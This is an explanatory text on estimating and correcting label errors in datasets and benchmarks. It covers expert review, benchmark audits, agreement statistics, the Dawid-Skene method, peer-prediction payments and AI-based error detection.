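TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, shows that a small sample isn't the only danger. According to the same survey, TACRED's creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but other researchers later checked the entire dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, although the survey treats it as a warning about small samples. Twenty mistakes in 300 items give a 95% interval from about 4% to 10%. If 23.9% of the items had been recognisably wrong, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 72 mistakes, and finding only 20 would have been almost impossible. The first reviewers probably overlooked mistakes, or the two teams disagreed about what counts as one.

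The effect of an imperfect reviewer is easy to calculate. Let p be the true error rate, m the share of wrong labels that the expert misses, and f the share of correct labels that the expert wrongly marks as mistakes. The expert will then report an error rate of about

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the expert misses 20% of mistakes and wrongly objects to 3% of correct labels. The expert catches 40 real mistakes but also marks about 29 correct labels as wrong. The reported error rate is 6.9% instead of 5%, and about four in ten of the labels marked wrong are actually correct. Reviewing more labels wouldn't correct this, because the confidence interval would shrink around the wrong number.

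A buyer who knows m and f can calculate the true rate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by 1 − m − f. The buyer can estimate m and f by slipping some labels already known to be right or wrong into the expert's sample. These labels are known-answer tasks for the expert, so somebody has to produce another correct answer key.

Mistakes in an answer key also make good annotators more likely to fail. On a 20-task test with a pass mark of 16, two wrong answers in the key reduce the chance that an annotator with 90% accuracy passes from 96% to about 77%.

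### Errors in tests written by experts

In 2026, audits of three well-known AI benchmarks found many errors in material that experts had written or checked. A benchmark is a set of problems for comparing AI models. Like a known-answer task, it needs correct answers or some other way to mark responses. Its makers usually take more care over the answer key than a buyer would over the labels for a few hundred photographs.

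FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Over 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and other experts checked every problem (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). When Epoch had a random subsample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before releasing a corrected version. The corrected version came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

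The gap between one in 20 and 42% is too large to be due to chance. If 42% of the problems had contained errors that a second reviewer could recognise, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one such problem less than once in a thousand tries. The benchmark grew after 2024, so later problems may have been worse, but the second reviewers probably also missed many errors. The 42% can include ambiguous or badly stated problems as well as ones with wrong answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". After the correction, all the models scored higher, but their ranking stayed similar.

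The other two audits concern programming. In SWE-bench, a model is given a description of a software fault and changes the code to fix it. The model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. These tests act as the answer key, but they can wrongly reject a good solution or accept a bad one.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems by having 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The developers had first passed a test based on 50 hand-labelled examples. Three developers independently labelled each problem, and OpenAI used the most severe label. It filtered out 68.3% of the problems and then chose 500 for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

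Those 500 still contained many flawed problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team confirmed any issue they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the problems to have serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description omitted.

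The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tests are one reason a good model fails. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. The 362 may also include problems whose tests accept bad solutions, because a model's failures don't reveal those.

OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 because of an audit it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the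 other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

The engineers were more likely than the agents to find that tests checked too little. They named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any broken tasks among them.

AI models helped find the errors in all three audits, but people made the final decisions. OpenAI also has an interest in the results because flawed tests can lower its own models' scores. These error rates won't apply to ordinary annotation, since deciding whether a photograph shows a cat is much easier than checking a research-level proof. But they show that hiring experts, and even having other experts check their work, doesn't guarantee a correct answer key.

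### Second reviewers, adjudication and blind review

A second expert can catch some of the mistakes the first one misses. Suppose two experts separately review the same 500 labels, of which 25 are wrong, and each misses 20% of the mistakes and wrongly objects to 3% of the correct labels. Each expert would miss five mistakes and raise about 14 false alarms. If their errors are independent, they will both miss about one mistake and will rarely raise the same false alarm. They will disagree about roughly 36 labels, which a third person can settle without reading the other 464.

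Settling such conflicts is called adjudication. The simplest method is a majority vote, which 34% of the labelling projects in Klie and colleagues' survey used to combine annotators' labels. In 14%, skilled people reviewed the labels and decided. Another 46% reported their method unclearly or not at all. A vote takes little effort, but it can overrule the one person who noticed a subtle problem. A good adjudicator can side with that person, although the result then depends on the adjudicator's judgment.

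OpenAI's 2024 approach, which discarded a problem if even one of its three labels was severe, is the most cautious. It catches more mistakes but also throws away many sound problems. That's acceptable when there are plenty to choose from, but the same rule would be a poor way to decide whether an annotator had made a mistake.

The overlap between two experts' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes both missed. In the example above, each expert found 20 real mistakes, and 16 of these were found by both. The second expert thus found 80% of the mistakes the first expert found. If the second expert also found 80% of all mistakes, there are about 20/0.8 = 25 in total. Together the experts found 24, so about one remains.

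This calculation and the benefit of a second review both depend on the experts making their errors independently. They often won't, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to see. If both experts find the same 20 mistakes and miss the same five, the calculation will estimate that none remain. Three developers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and some flawed ones still got through, so it's unwise to assume that every extra reviewer removes a fixed share of the remaining mistakes.

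Experts' errors are also less independent when the experts can see one another's verdicts or the label they are judging. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators who saw a suggested class for an object in an image were more likely to choose that class than annotators who saw no suggestion, though the size of the effect varied between datasets. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reports that grammatical annotations made by correcting a program's output were worse than those based on human work. It also cites earlier research in which experts showed the same bias to a lesser degree.

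In a blind review, the expert labels the item without seeing the annotator's answer, and the buyer then compares the two. This takes longer than marking an existing label right or wrong. It also makes the expert's mistakes look like the annotator's, so someone should adjudicate the differences before the annotator loses pay or work.

The buyer can also hide the annotator's identity. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who check each annotator's work separately quickly form an opinion of that person. They may then overlook mistakes by someone they trust, or judge acceptable work by someone else too harshly. Mixing labels from several annotators in random order avoids this with almost no extra effort.

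An expert can still use other people's reasoning after forming a first opinion. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers judge each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they consulted the AI system's analysis. They escalated disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. A buyer could do the same with ordinary labels by recording the expert's answer before and after showing them the annotator's label and any explanation, and keeping both answers.

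## What can agreement among annotators reveal without an answer key?

A buyer who has no answer key and no trusted expert can still give the same items to several annotators and compare their labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead, because people who label without looking at the items also agree some of the time. Suppose two annotators choose between A and B, agree on 80% of the items, and each pick A 70% of the time. If their choices had nothing to do with the items, they would both pick A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the items and both pick B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance.

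Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two annotators' kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

The same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60 if each annotator picked A half the time, and −0.11 if each picked A 90% of the time. In the second case, each annotator picks B on 10% of the items, and all of those picks must be disagreements to make up the 20% of items on which they differ, so the two never agree on B. If B means "harmful photograph", their 80% agreement doesn't help a buyer find harmful photographs.

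Kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle more than two annotators, missing labels, and labels on a scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 stars as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. When two annotators disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the items, their error rates average at least 10%. But they could both be wrong on some or all of the other 80%.

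### Working out who is accurate

With three annotators, agreement can show who is more accurate if their mistakes are independent. Two annotators with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose Ana agrees with each of Ben and Carl on 58% of the items, while Ben and Carl agree on only 52%. If all three do better than guessing, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ana and 60% for the other two.

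Real projects have many annotators, who each label different items and make different kinds of mistakes. The standard method for them comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates of people who recorded information about patients, even when nobody knew the true answer. Jin and colleagues describe the method in detail. It works as follows:

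1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's pattern of errors. This is a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the annotator gives each label to items of each true class. Also estimate how common each class is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how likely each possible label is to be the true one. For each candidate, multiply how common it is by the probability that each annotator would have given the label they gave, then scale the results to add up to 1.
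4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they barely change.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl label 1,000 items with two equally common classes, and the method estimates a single accuracy for each of them. On average, all three will agree on 340 items, Ana will be outvoted on 180, and Ben and Carl will be outvoted on 240 each. Assuming the majority is always right gives an accuracy of 82% for Ana and 76% for Ben and Carl. These first estimates are too high for Ben and Carl because their own votes helped decide which labels counted as correct.

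Even so, these estimates imply that Ana has a 31% chance of being right when the other two outvote her. The next round uses that figure, and the estimate for Ben and Carl falls to 70%. On the sixth recalculation, Ana's chance of being right against both of them passes 50%. The estimates eventually reach the true values of 90%, 60% and 60%, but they take hundreds of rounds to get within a percentage point. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but it can settle on estimates that are better than similar ones without being the best overall. A poor first guess makes this more likely.

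### How one annotator can outweigh three

When two labels are equally likely beforehand and errors are independent, the final probabilities amount to the same weighted vote that a buyer can base on known-answer tasks, where an annotator who is right with probability p has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is about 2.2 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time, but only about 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time. If three of the weaker annotators say "dog" and the better one says "cat", "cat" wins by about 2.2 to 1.2 and has about a 73% probability of being correct. It would take six of the weaker annotators to outvote the better one.

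The confusion matrix also makes labels from people with consistent biases useful. If someone has misread the instructions and swaps "cat" and "dog" 90% of the time, their labels are as informative as those of someone who is right 90% of the time, and the method in effect swaps them back. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the method to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health, both to combine the ratings and to find out what kinds of errors each anaesthetist made.

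The method needs many labels per annotator, especially if there are many classes. Jin and colleagues mention an image dataset with 120 dog breeds. Each annotator's confusion matrix for it has 14,400 entries, and an annotator who labels 400 photographs leaves nearly all of those entries empty. One solution is to group annotators who make similar mistakes and estimate each annotator's matrix partly from the group's labels. A buyer who has some known-answer tasks can also set the true labels of those items to the known answers, which improves the estimates for everything else.

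The basic method assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on every item of the same class. A later model called GLAD drops this assumption. It gives the probability of a correct label as

1 / (1 + exp(−e / exp(d)))

where e is the annotator's ability and d is the item's difficulty. Someone with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, but only 69% of the time on one of difficulty 1. Allowing for difficulty prevents the model from treating annotators as careless just because they received the hard photographs.

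### Paying annotators for agreement

Agreement can also help motivate annotators. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers compare with those of others who did the same tasks. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever their answers match, but both can then earn the maximum by always answering A without looking at the tasks.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a simple way to remove this reward. For each item, an annotator earns

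R = M − [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

M is 1 if the annotator matches a randomly chosen peer on that item and 0 otherwise. The fractions f and g are how often the annotator and the peer, respectively, answered A on items they did not share. The term in brackets is the agreement expected from people who answer without looking at the item. The numerator of Cohen's kappa uses the same correction, but here it determines the annotator's pay.

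If both annotators always answer A, M and the part in brackets are both 1, so they earn nothing. An annotator who always answers A also earns nothing when paired with a careful peer. If the peer answers A on 70% of the items, the two match 70% of the time, and the formula subtracts 0.7. Tossing a coin with the right bias also earns zero on average.

Annotators earn more when they work carefully. If both classes are equally common and both annotators are right 80% of the time, they match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the items and earn an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per item. If one of them improves to 90%, the average rises to 0.24. The buyer multiplies these amounts by a sum of money large enough to cover the effort. That sum has to be much larger when one class is rare, because two annotators with 80% accuracy earn only about 0.03 per item if 95% of the items are A.

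Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, each annotator does best by doing the same. They also showed that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays anyone more. They assumed that every item has one of two true labels, that annotators who try are right at least half the time, that those who don't try can only guess, and that nobody colludes. It is plausible that nobody colludes if annotators don't know who their peers are, but it is harder to accept that people who don't try can only guess.

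### When agreement rewards the wrong answer

People who want to save effort rarely have to guess at random, because most items have some feature that everyone can see at a glance. In a preference comparison, one reply is usually longer. If all annotators pick the longer reply, and it appears first half the time, they agree on every item and the formula subtracts only 0.5. They score 0.5 per item, nearly three times as much as careful annotators with 80% accuracy. They don't have to talk to one another, since the same shortcut may occur to them all. Pasting every item into the same chatbot would also work. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to data that includes chatbot-generated labels.

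Honest annotators can also share a mistake. The agreement rates of Ana, Ben and Carl would be the same if their accuracies were 10%, 40% and 40%, because two people who are usually wrong also tend to match. The buyer therefore has to assume that most annotators are better than chance. That assumption is usually safe when they are labelling cats and dogs, but less safe on questions where most people believe a misconception.

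When most annotators share a mistake, someone who gets it right can look like a bad annotator. Suppose nine people without medical training and one doctor label 100 statements about drugs as true or false, and half the statements are true. The nine share misconceptions that make them all get the same 20 wrong, and the doctor gets everything right. The Dawid-Skene method will estimate that the nine are nearly perfect and that the doctor is right only 80% of the time. If the nine also answer "true" half the time, peer prediction will pay the doctor an average of about 0.3 per item, and pay the others about 0.5 when they're compared with one another.

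Differences in taste cause the same problem, and are one reason agreement tends to be lower in preference datasets than in tasks with clear answers. The Dawid-Skene method assumes each item has one true label, even when there isn't one. If 70% of annotators always prefer the longer reply and 30% always prefer the shorter one, the method would estimate that the 30% are almost always wrong. It would then count their votes in reverse, as further evidence for the longer reply.

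### Checking a few items against the truth

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks against known answers as very wasteful but left out the formal argument. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reached the opposite conclusion. Its main example was students grading one another's essays. Students can judge an essay by its length and spelling without following its argument, and those who do will give similar grades.

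Most peer-prediction schemes in the literature work without advance knowledge of how people's observations are distributed. It has been proved that no such scheme can guarantee that honest, careful work pays best if annotators can see more than one feature of an item. The scheme receives only the annotators' reports, so it can't tell whether they agree about the quality of an essay or about its length.

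They then compared two ways of using a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, who can grade some of the essays. The first is to pay for agreement with the evaluator on checked items and pay a flat amount for the others. The second is to use peer prediction on the unchecked items. They proved that, for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of, the second way needs at least as many checks as the first, even though it uses more information.

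Suppose, for example, that careful work costs an annotator 2 cents' worth of effort per item and is right 90% of the time, while picking the longer reply takes no effort and is right 50% of the time. The buyer pays 50 cents for each correct answer on a checked item and a flat rate for every other item, and annotators don't know which items are checked. Careful work then earns an average of 20 cents more per checked item. Checking 10% of all items raises the average by 2 cents per item, which is enough to cover the effort, whatever other annotators do.

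Suppose the buyer instead pays 50 cents times the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward on unchecked items. If everyone picks the longer reply, they earn 25 cents per unchecked item. If one annotator switches to working carefully, they will match the others only half the time and earn nothing on unchecked items, so the buyer must check 60% of all items to make switching worthwhile. Checking 38% is enough to make everyone better off if they all switch together, but at that rate nobody would gain by switching first.

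The result depends on some strong assumptions. Gao and colleagues assumed that the trusted evaluations are unbiased, though they can be noisy. In the simplest version of the model, the shortcut takes no effort and leads everyone to the same answer. The researchers also assumed that rewards cost the organiser nothing, which makes sense for grades or online badges but not for wages. They report that a system with spot checks and flat rewards worked well over three years in a large class of their own. They describe the results of experiments on peer prediction as mixed. Participants reported honestly in some experiments but coordinated on uninformative answers in another.

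Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that Gao and colleagues fixed the size of the payments. In the example above, raising the reward for a correct answer on a checked item from 50 cents to $5 would cut the share of items to check from 10% to 1% without changing the average cost of the rewards, although annotators' pay would depend more on luck. Xu and colleagues also point out that Gao and colleagues paid for each item separately, whereas a tournament that pays annotators by rank can motivate them for less money. Their most serious objection is that the proof only covers cases where peer prediction is useless from the start, because the shared shortcut would pay better than honest work even if careful work took no effort.

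To compare the two approaches, they asked what share of items a buyer would have to check to motivate annotators as well as a given peer-prediction scheme does. They simulated 50 annotators who each labelled 50 items, with error patterns taken from a real Mechanical Turk dataset. When the annotators made a moderate effort, paying for simple matches worked better than checking 60% of the items, and a generalisation of the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme worked slightly worse than checking 50%. All the schemes did much worse when everyone made little effort, because annotators were then paid by comparison with peers who were mostly guessing.

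These results are encouraging for peer prediction, but the simulated annotators reported honestly and shared no shortcut. That is probably why paying for simple matches did so well, although real annotators could exploit it by always giving the same answer. Xu and colleagues accept that shared signals that take little effort to get could still be a very strong argument against peer prediction. Their example is annotators who judge a chatbot's replies by how authoritative they sound, which is much easier than checking whether they are true.

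If annotators share a shortcut or a misconception, checking only the items they disagree about won't reveal it. A buyer who has an expert for a few hours should therefore have the expert also check some items on which everyone agreed. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, a summary of their later work, also suggest letting the chance of a check depend on what annotators report. This might make it cheaper to catch people who agree without doing the work.

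## Can AI models find bad annotations?

An AI monitor can check every label in a dataset while the annotators are still working, whereas an expert with a few hours can check a few hundred. Some monitors are small models that learn from the dataset, and others are general language models that read each item and judge the annotator's work. Both kinds have found many errors that people missed, but they're better at finding errors than at measuring how common errors are.

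### Flagging improbable labels

Suppose annotators have labelled 10,000 photographs as cats or dogs and got most of them right. A model trained on these photographs will learn what cats look like in spite of the mistakes. If it gives a photograph labelled "dog" a 98% probability of showing a cat, someone should check that label again. Researchers call this automatic error detection. The model mustn't have trained on a photograph whose label it is used to check, because it may have memorised the wrong label. The usual solution is to divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four of them and predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat this until every photograph has a prediction.

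A model can be more confident about some classes than others, so a single cut-off for all of them would work badly. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set a separate threshold for each class:

t_j = the average of p_j(x) over all items x labelled j

Here p_j(x) is the model's predicted probability that item x belongs to class j. An item with a label other than j counts as a probable error if p_j(x) is at least t_j. If an item reaches the threshold for several classes, the method picks the most probable one.

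Suppose the photographs labelled "cat" have an average cat probability of 0.9, and those labelled "dog" have an average dog probability of 0.7. A photograph labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 is then counted as a probable error. One labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.8 is not, even though the model favours "cat", because 0.8 is below the average for photographs labelled "cat". The method uses the counts of probable errors to estimate how many labels are wrong in total. A common way to choose which labels to flag is to take that many, starting with the least plausible. The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. This is partly reasonable, since people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub, but it ignores that people make more mistakes on blurred photographs than on sharp ones.

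*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known datasets. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item, and a flag counted as correct if fewer than three of them agreed with the original label. On average, 51% of the flags were correct. The share ranged from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with very few errors, to 90% for a set of audio clips.

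A model can correctly flag a bad label without suggesting the right one. In 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 labels and the workers rejected 2,916 of them, but a majority accepted the model's alternative in only 1,428 cases. The method also flagged some unusual pictures that were labelled correctly, such as an aeroplane seen from the pilot's seat, and a buyer who deleted every flagged item would lose these.

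*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gave further reason for caution. It compared confident learning's results with human judgments of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and reported a mismatch between the errors the method found and the ones people recognised. By then there were many competing methods, but researchers had rarely tried them on the same data. For *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), Klie, Webber and Gurevych therefore reimplemented 18 of them and compared them on nine English datasets.

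### CriticGPT and planted errors

Language models can also check work that doesn't fit into a few classes, such as a review of a computer program. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that read a question and an answer and listed problems with the answer. OpenAI described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers needed answers with known problems to measure how many CriticGPT missed, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each bug. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered programs without help, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

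The models also reported more bugs that didn't exist and raised more trivial objections than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also made more false claims. When contractors edited CriticGPT's lists, the edited lists contained fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT's own lists, but more than the lists people wrote alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not about programming. When CriticGPT found a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

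The gap between 24% and 6% may overstate how much CriticGPT helped reviewers spot mistakes. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already found a problem, so they were probably worse than average. The reviewers had also read the critique, which may have persuaded some of them to object to acceptable answers.

### What newer models can do

More recent studies have used language models to decide which labels people should review. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two experienced reviewers first examined 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and judged about 42% of the translations in each to be wrong. Some of these errors came from GPT-4, which generated the MALLS translations, although the dataset's makers had described the part reviewed here as human-checked.

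The researchers then gave the original translations to Google's Gemma 4, which accepted each one, rejected it or marked it as uncertain. It also proposed a replacement for each translation it didn't accept. Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO translations. A simulated reviewer who made no mistakes checked the uncertain translations first, then the rejected ones, then the accepted ones. This reviewer had to check about 20% of FOLIO, or 5% of MALLS, to reach 90% accuracy. Checking the original translations in random order would have required reviewing 76% of either dataset.

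Most of the saving for MALLS came from Gemma's replacements, which were already in the dataset when the simulated review began, rather than from choosing the right items to review. Correcting 5% of the translations could only raise accuracy from 58% to 63% at most. If a monitor flags labels without replacing them, a reviewer has to correct at least 32% of the dataset to raise accuracy from 58% to 90%, even if every flag is right.

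Replacing labels automatically is risky when they are already good. The researchers also tried their method on 213 translations that instructors had validated, and accuracy fell by up to five percentage points.

In other projects, people made the final decision about each flag. For *LAMUS* (2026), a GPT model checked the labels on sentences from Texas criminal cases. It flagged a sentence if it disagreed with the human label or assigned high enough confidence to an alternative. The researchers then reread each flagged sentence in context. They report that this reduced the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly one-fifth, which would leave most of them uncorrected.

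Models can also find errors that annotators missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a dataset in which annotators had explained the factual errors in texts but often missed some. The researchers told a language model to suggest as many errors as it could. Annotators then reviewed the suggestions, and the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. The annotators couldn't decide whether some suggestions were errors, so the researchers dropped 181 examples.

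With preference comparisons, a monitor, like an expert, may disagree with the annotator over taste. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean four preference datasets, which included labels from both people and AI models. They trained a Llama model on each version of the data and had a separate reward model score its replies. Removing the comparisons that GPT-4o judged wrong raised the average score for three datasets but lowered it for the fourth. The best method on all four was to remove comparisons when more than half of six reward models disagreed with the label.

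When Yeh and Li reversed the labels that differed from GPT-4o's, instead of removing them, the scores were lower than with the original data on all four datasets. This suggests that a single model's judgment is a poor replacement for a preference label. The success of the six reward models is harder to interpret, because they may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model that scored the results.

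### Scoring annotators by how predictable they are

A monitor that judges labels one at a time can mistake an unusual opinion for carelessness. *ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether each annotator's labels were consistent with each other. For example, someone who marks a mild insult as offensive but a much harsher insult to the same group as harmless may not be reading carefully.

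The researchers put ten comments that an annotator had labelled into a language model's prompt and asked the model to predict how that annotator had labelled other comments. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the pattern from the prompt without further training. The researchers measured the predictions by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false predictions of a class. They removed annotators whose score was below a threshold.

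They tested this on two collections of online comments. They took 20,000 Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments from the first, Toxicity Ratings. The second, VOICED, has 2,338 YouTube comments about American cable news networks, labelled by 726 people. Using the small model Mistral-7B and a threshold of 0.45, they kept about 70% of the annotators in Toxicity Ratings and 55% in VOICED, and over 80% of the comments in each.

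The researchers then combined the remaining labels within each political group and tested how well Mistral could predict the group's view. They compared this with CrowdTruth, an older method that scores people by their agreement with others. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Group | Toxicity Ratings, agreement | Toxicity Ratings, predictability | VOICED, agreement | VOICED, predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
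| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

The lowest-scoring annotators also tended to be the same across language models. For each model, the researchers took the half of the annotators with the lowest scores, then compared these halves between pairs of models. The annotators in both halves made up between 60% and 68% of those in at least one, compared with about 33% expected for two halves chosen at random.

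But these results don't show that the people removed were careless, and nobody independently established who was. The method removes annotators whose labels Mistral can't predict, and the final test measures how well Mistral predicts the remaining labels. Scores could therefore rise even if everyone removed had been careful but had complicated opinions.

The individual scores are also rough. Annotators in Toxicity Ratings labelled comments in sets of 20, so a person who completed one set had only ten labels left for the test. Someone who marks every comment as offensive is also easy to predict. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish inconsistency from justified disagreement. A low score is therefore a reason to read some of the person's labels, but not to dismiss them.

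### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct labels. The results will be, on average:

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 8.75% of the labels, and only 46% of its flags are real errors. There are 19 times as many correct labels as wrong ones, so flagging even a small share of the correct ones produces many false alarms. If 20% of the labels were wrong, 80% of the same monitor's flags would be real errors. This is probably one reason confident learning did so badly on MNIST, which has hardly any errors.

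The flagged labels alone don't give the error rate, because the monitor chose them for looking wrong. An expert who reviewed all 875 would find 46% of them wrong, far above the true rate of 5%. Dividing the 400 confirmed errors by all 10,000 labels gives 4%, which is too low because it leaves out the 100 errors the monitor missed. For the same reason, Northcutt and colleagues describe their average error rate of 3.3% across ten datasets as a lower bound.

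The buyer can correct for this by having the expert also review a random sample of the unflagged labels. If the expert finds three errors in 300 of them, there are probably about 91 among all 9,125. Adding the 400 confirmed errors gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%. A simple random sample of the same total size, 1,175 labels, would give a similarly precise estimate, but the expert would find only about 59 errors to correct.

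### Calculating the error rate from the flags

A buyer who knows how accurate the monitor is can estimate the error rate without reviewing any of the flags. The correction is the same as for an expert who makes mistakes. If the monitor flags a share q of all labels, a share s of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, the true error rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or exactly 5%. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' answers.

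Planting errors is one way to measure s. The buyer takes labels that experts have verified, changes some of them to wrong ones and runs the monitor on the mixture. If it flags 160 of 200 planted errors and 10 of 200 correct labels, the estimates are 80% for s and 5% for f. The formula can use these estimates even though half of the test labels are wrong and only 5% of the real ones are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it only requires the monitor to flag wrong labels at the same rate in the test as in the real data, and likewise for correct labels. Some other correction methods give biased results when the share of wrong labels differs between the test and the real data.

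The calculated error rate is very sensitive to f. With a flag rate of 8.75%, a buyer who believes f is 3% will calculate an error rate of 7.5%, while one who believes it is 7% will calculate 2.4%. If the buyer overestimates f by enough, the result can be negative. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the monitor. Their variance formula gives a margin of about four percentage points on either side of the 5% estimate when the monitor is tested on 200 planted errors and 200 correct labels.

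If an expert reviewed 400 randomly chosen labels, the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. For a single batch, the buyer would therefore get a better estimate by ignoring the monitor. According to Lee and colleagues' formula for large samples, a monitor that is equally accurate on wrong and correct labels must be right about 96% of the time to beat direct review when 5% of the labels are wrong. If half the labels are wrong, being right about 85% of the time is enough.

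Lee and colleagues also tested seven language models on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' replies. None of the seven, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to improve on using the human votes directly. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

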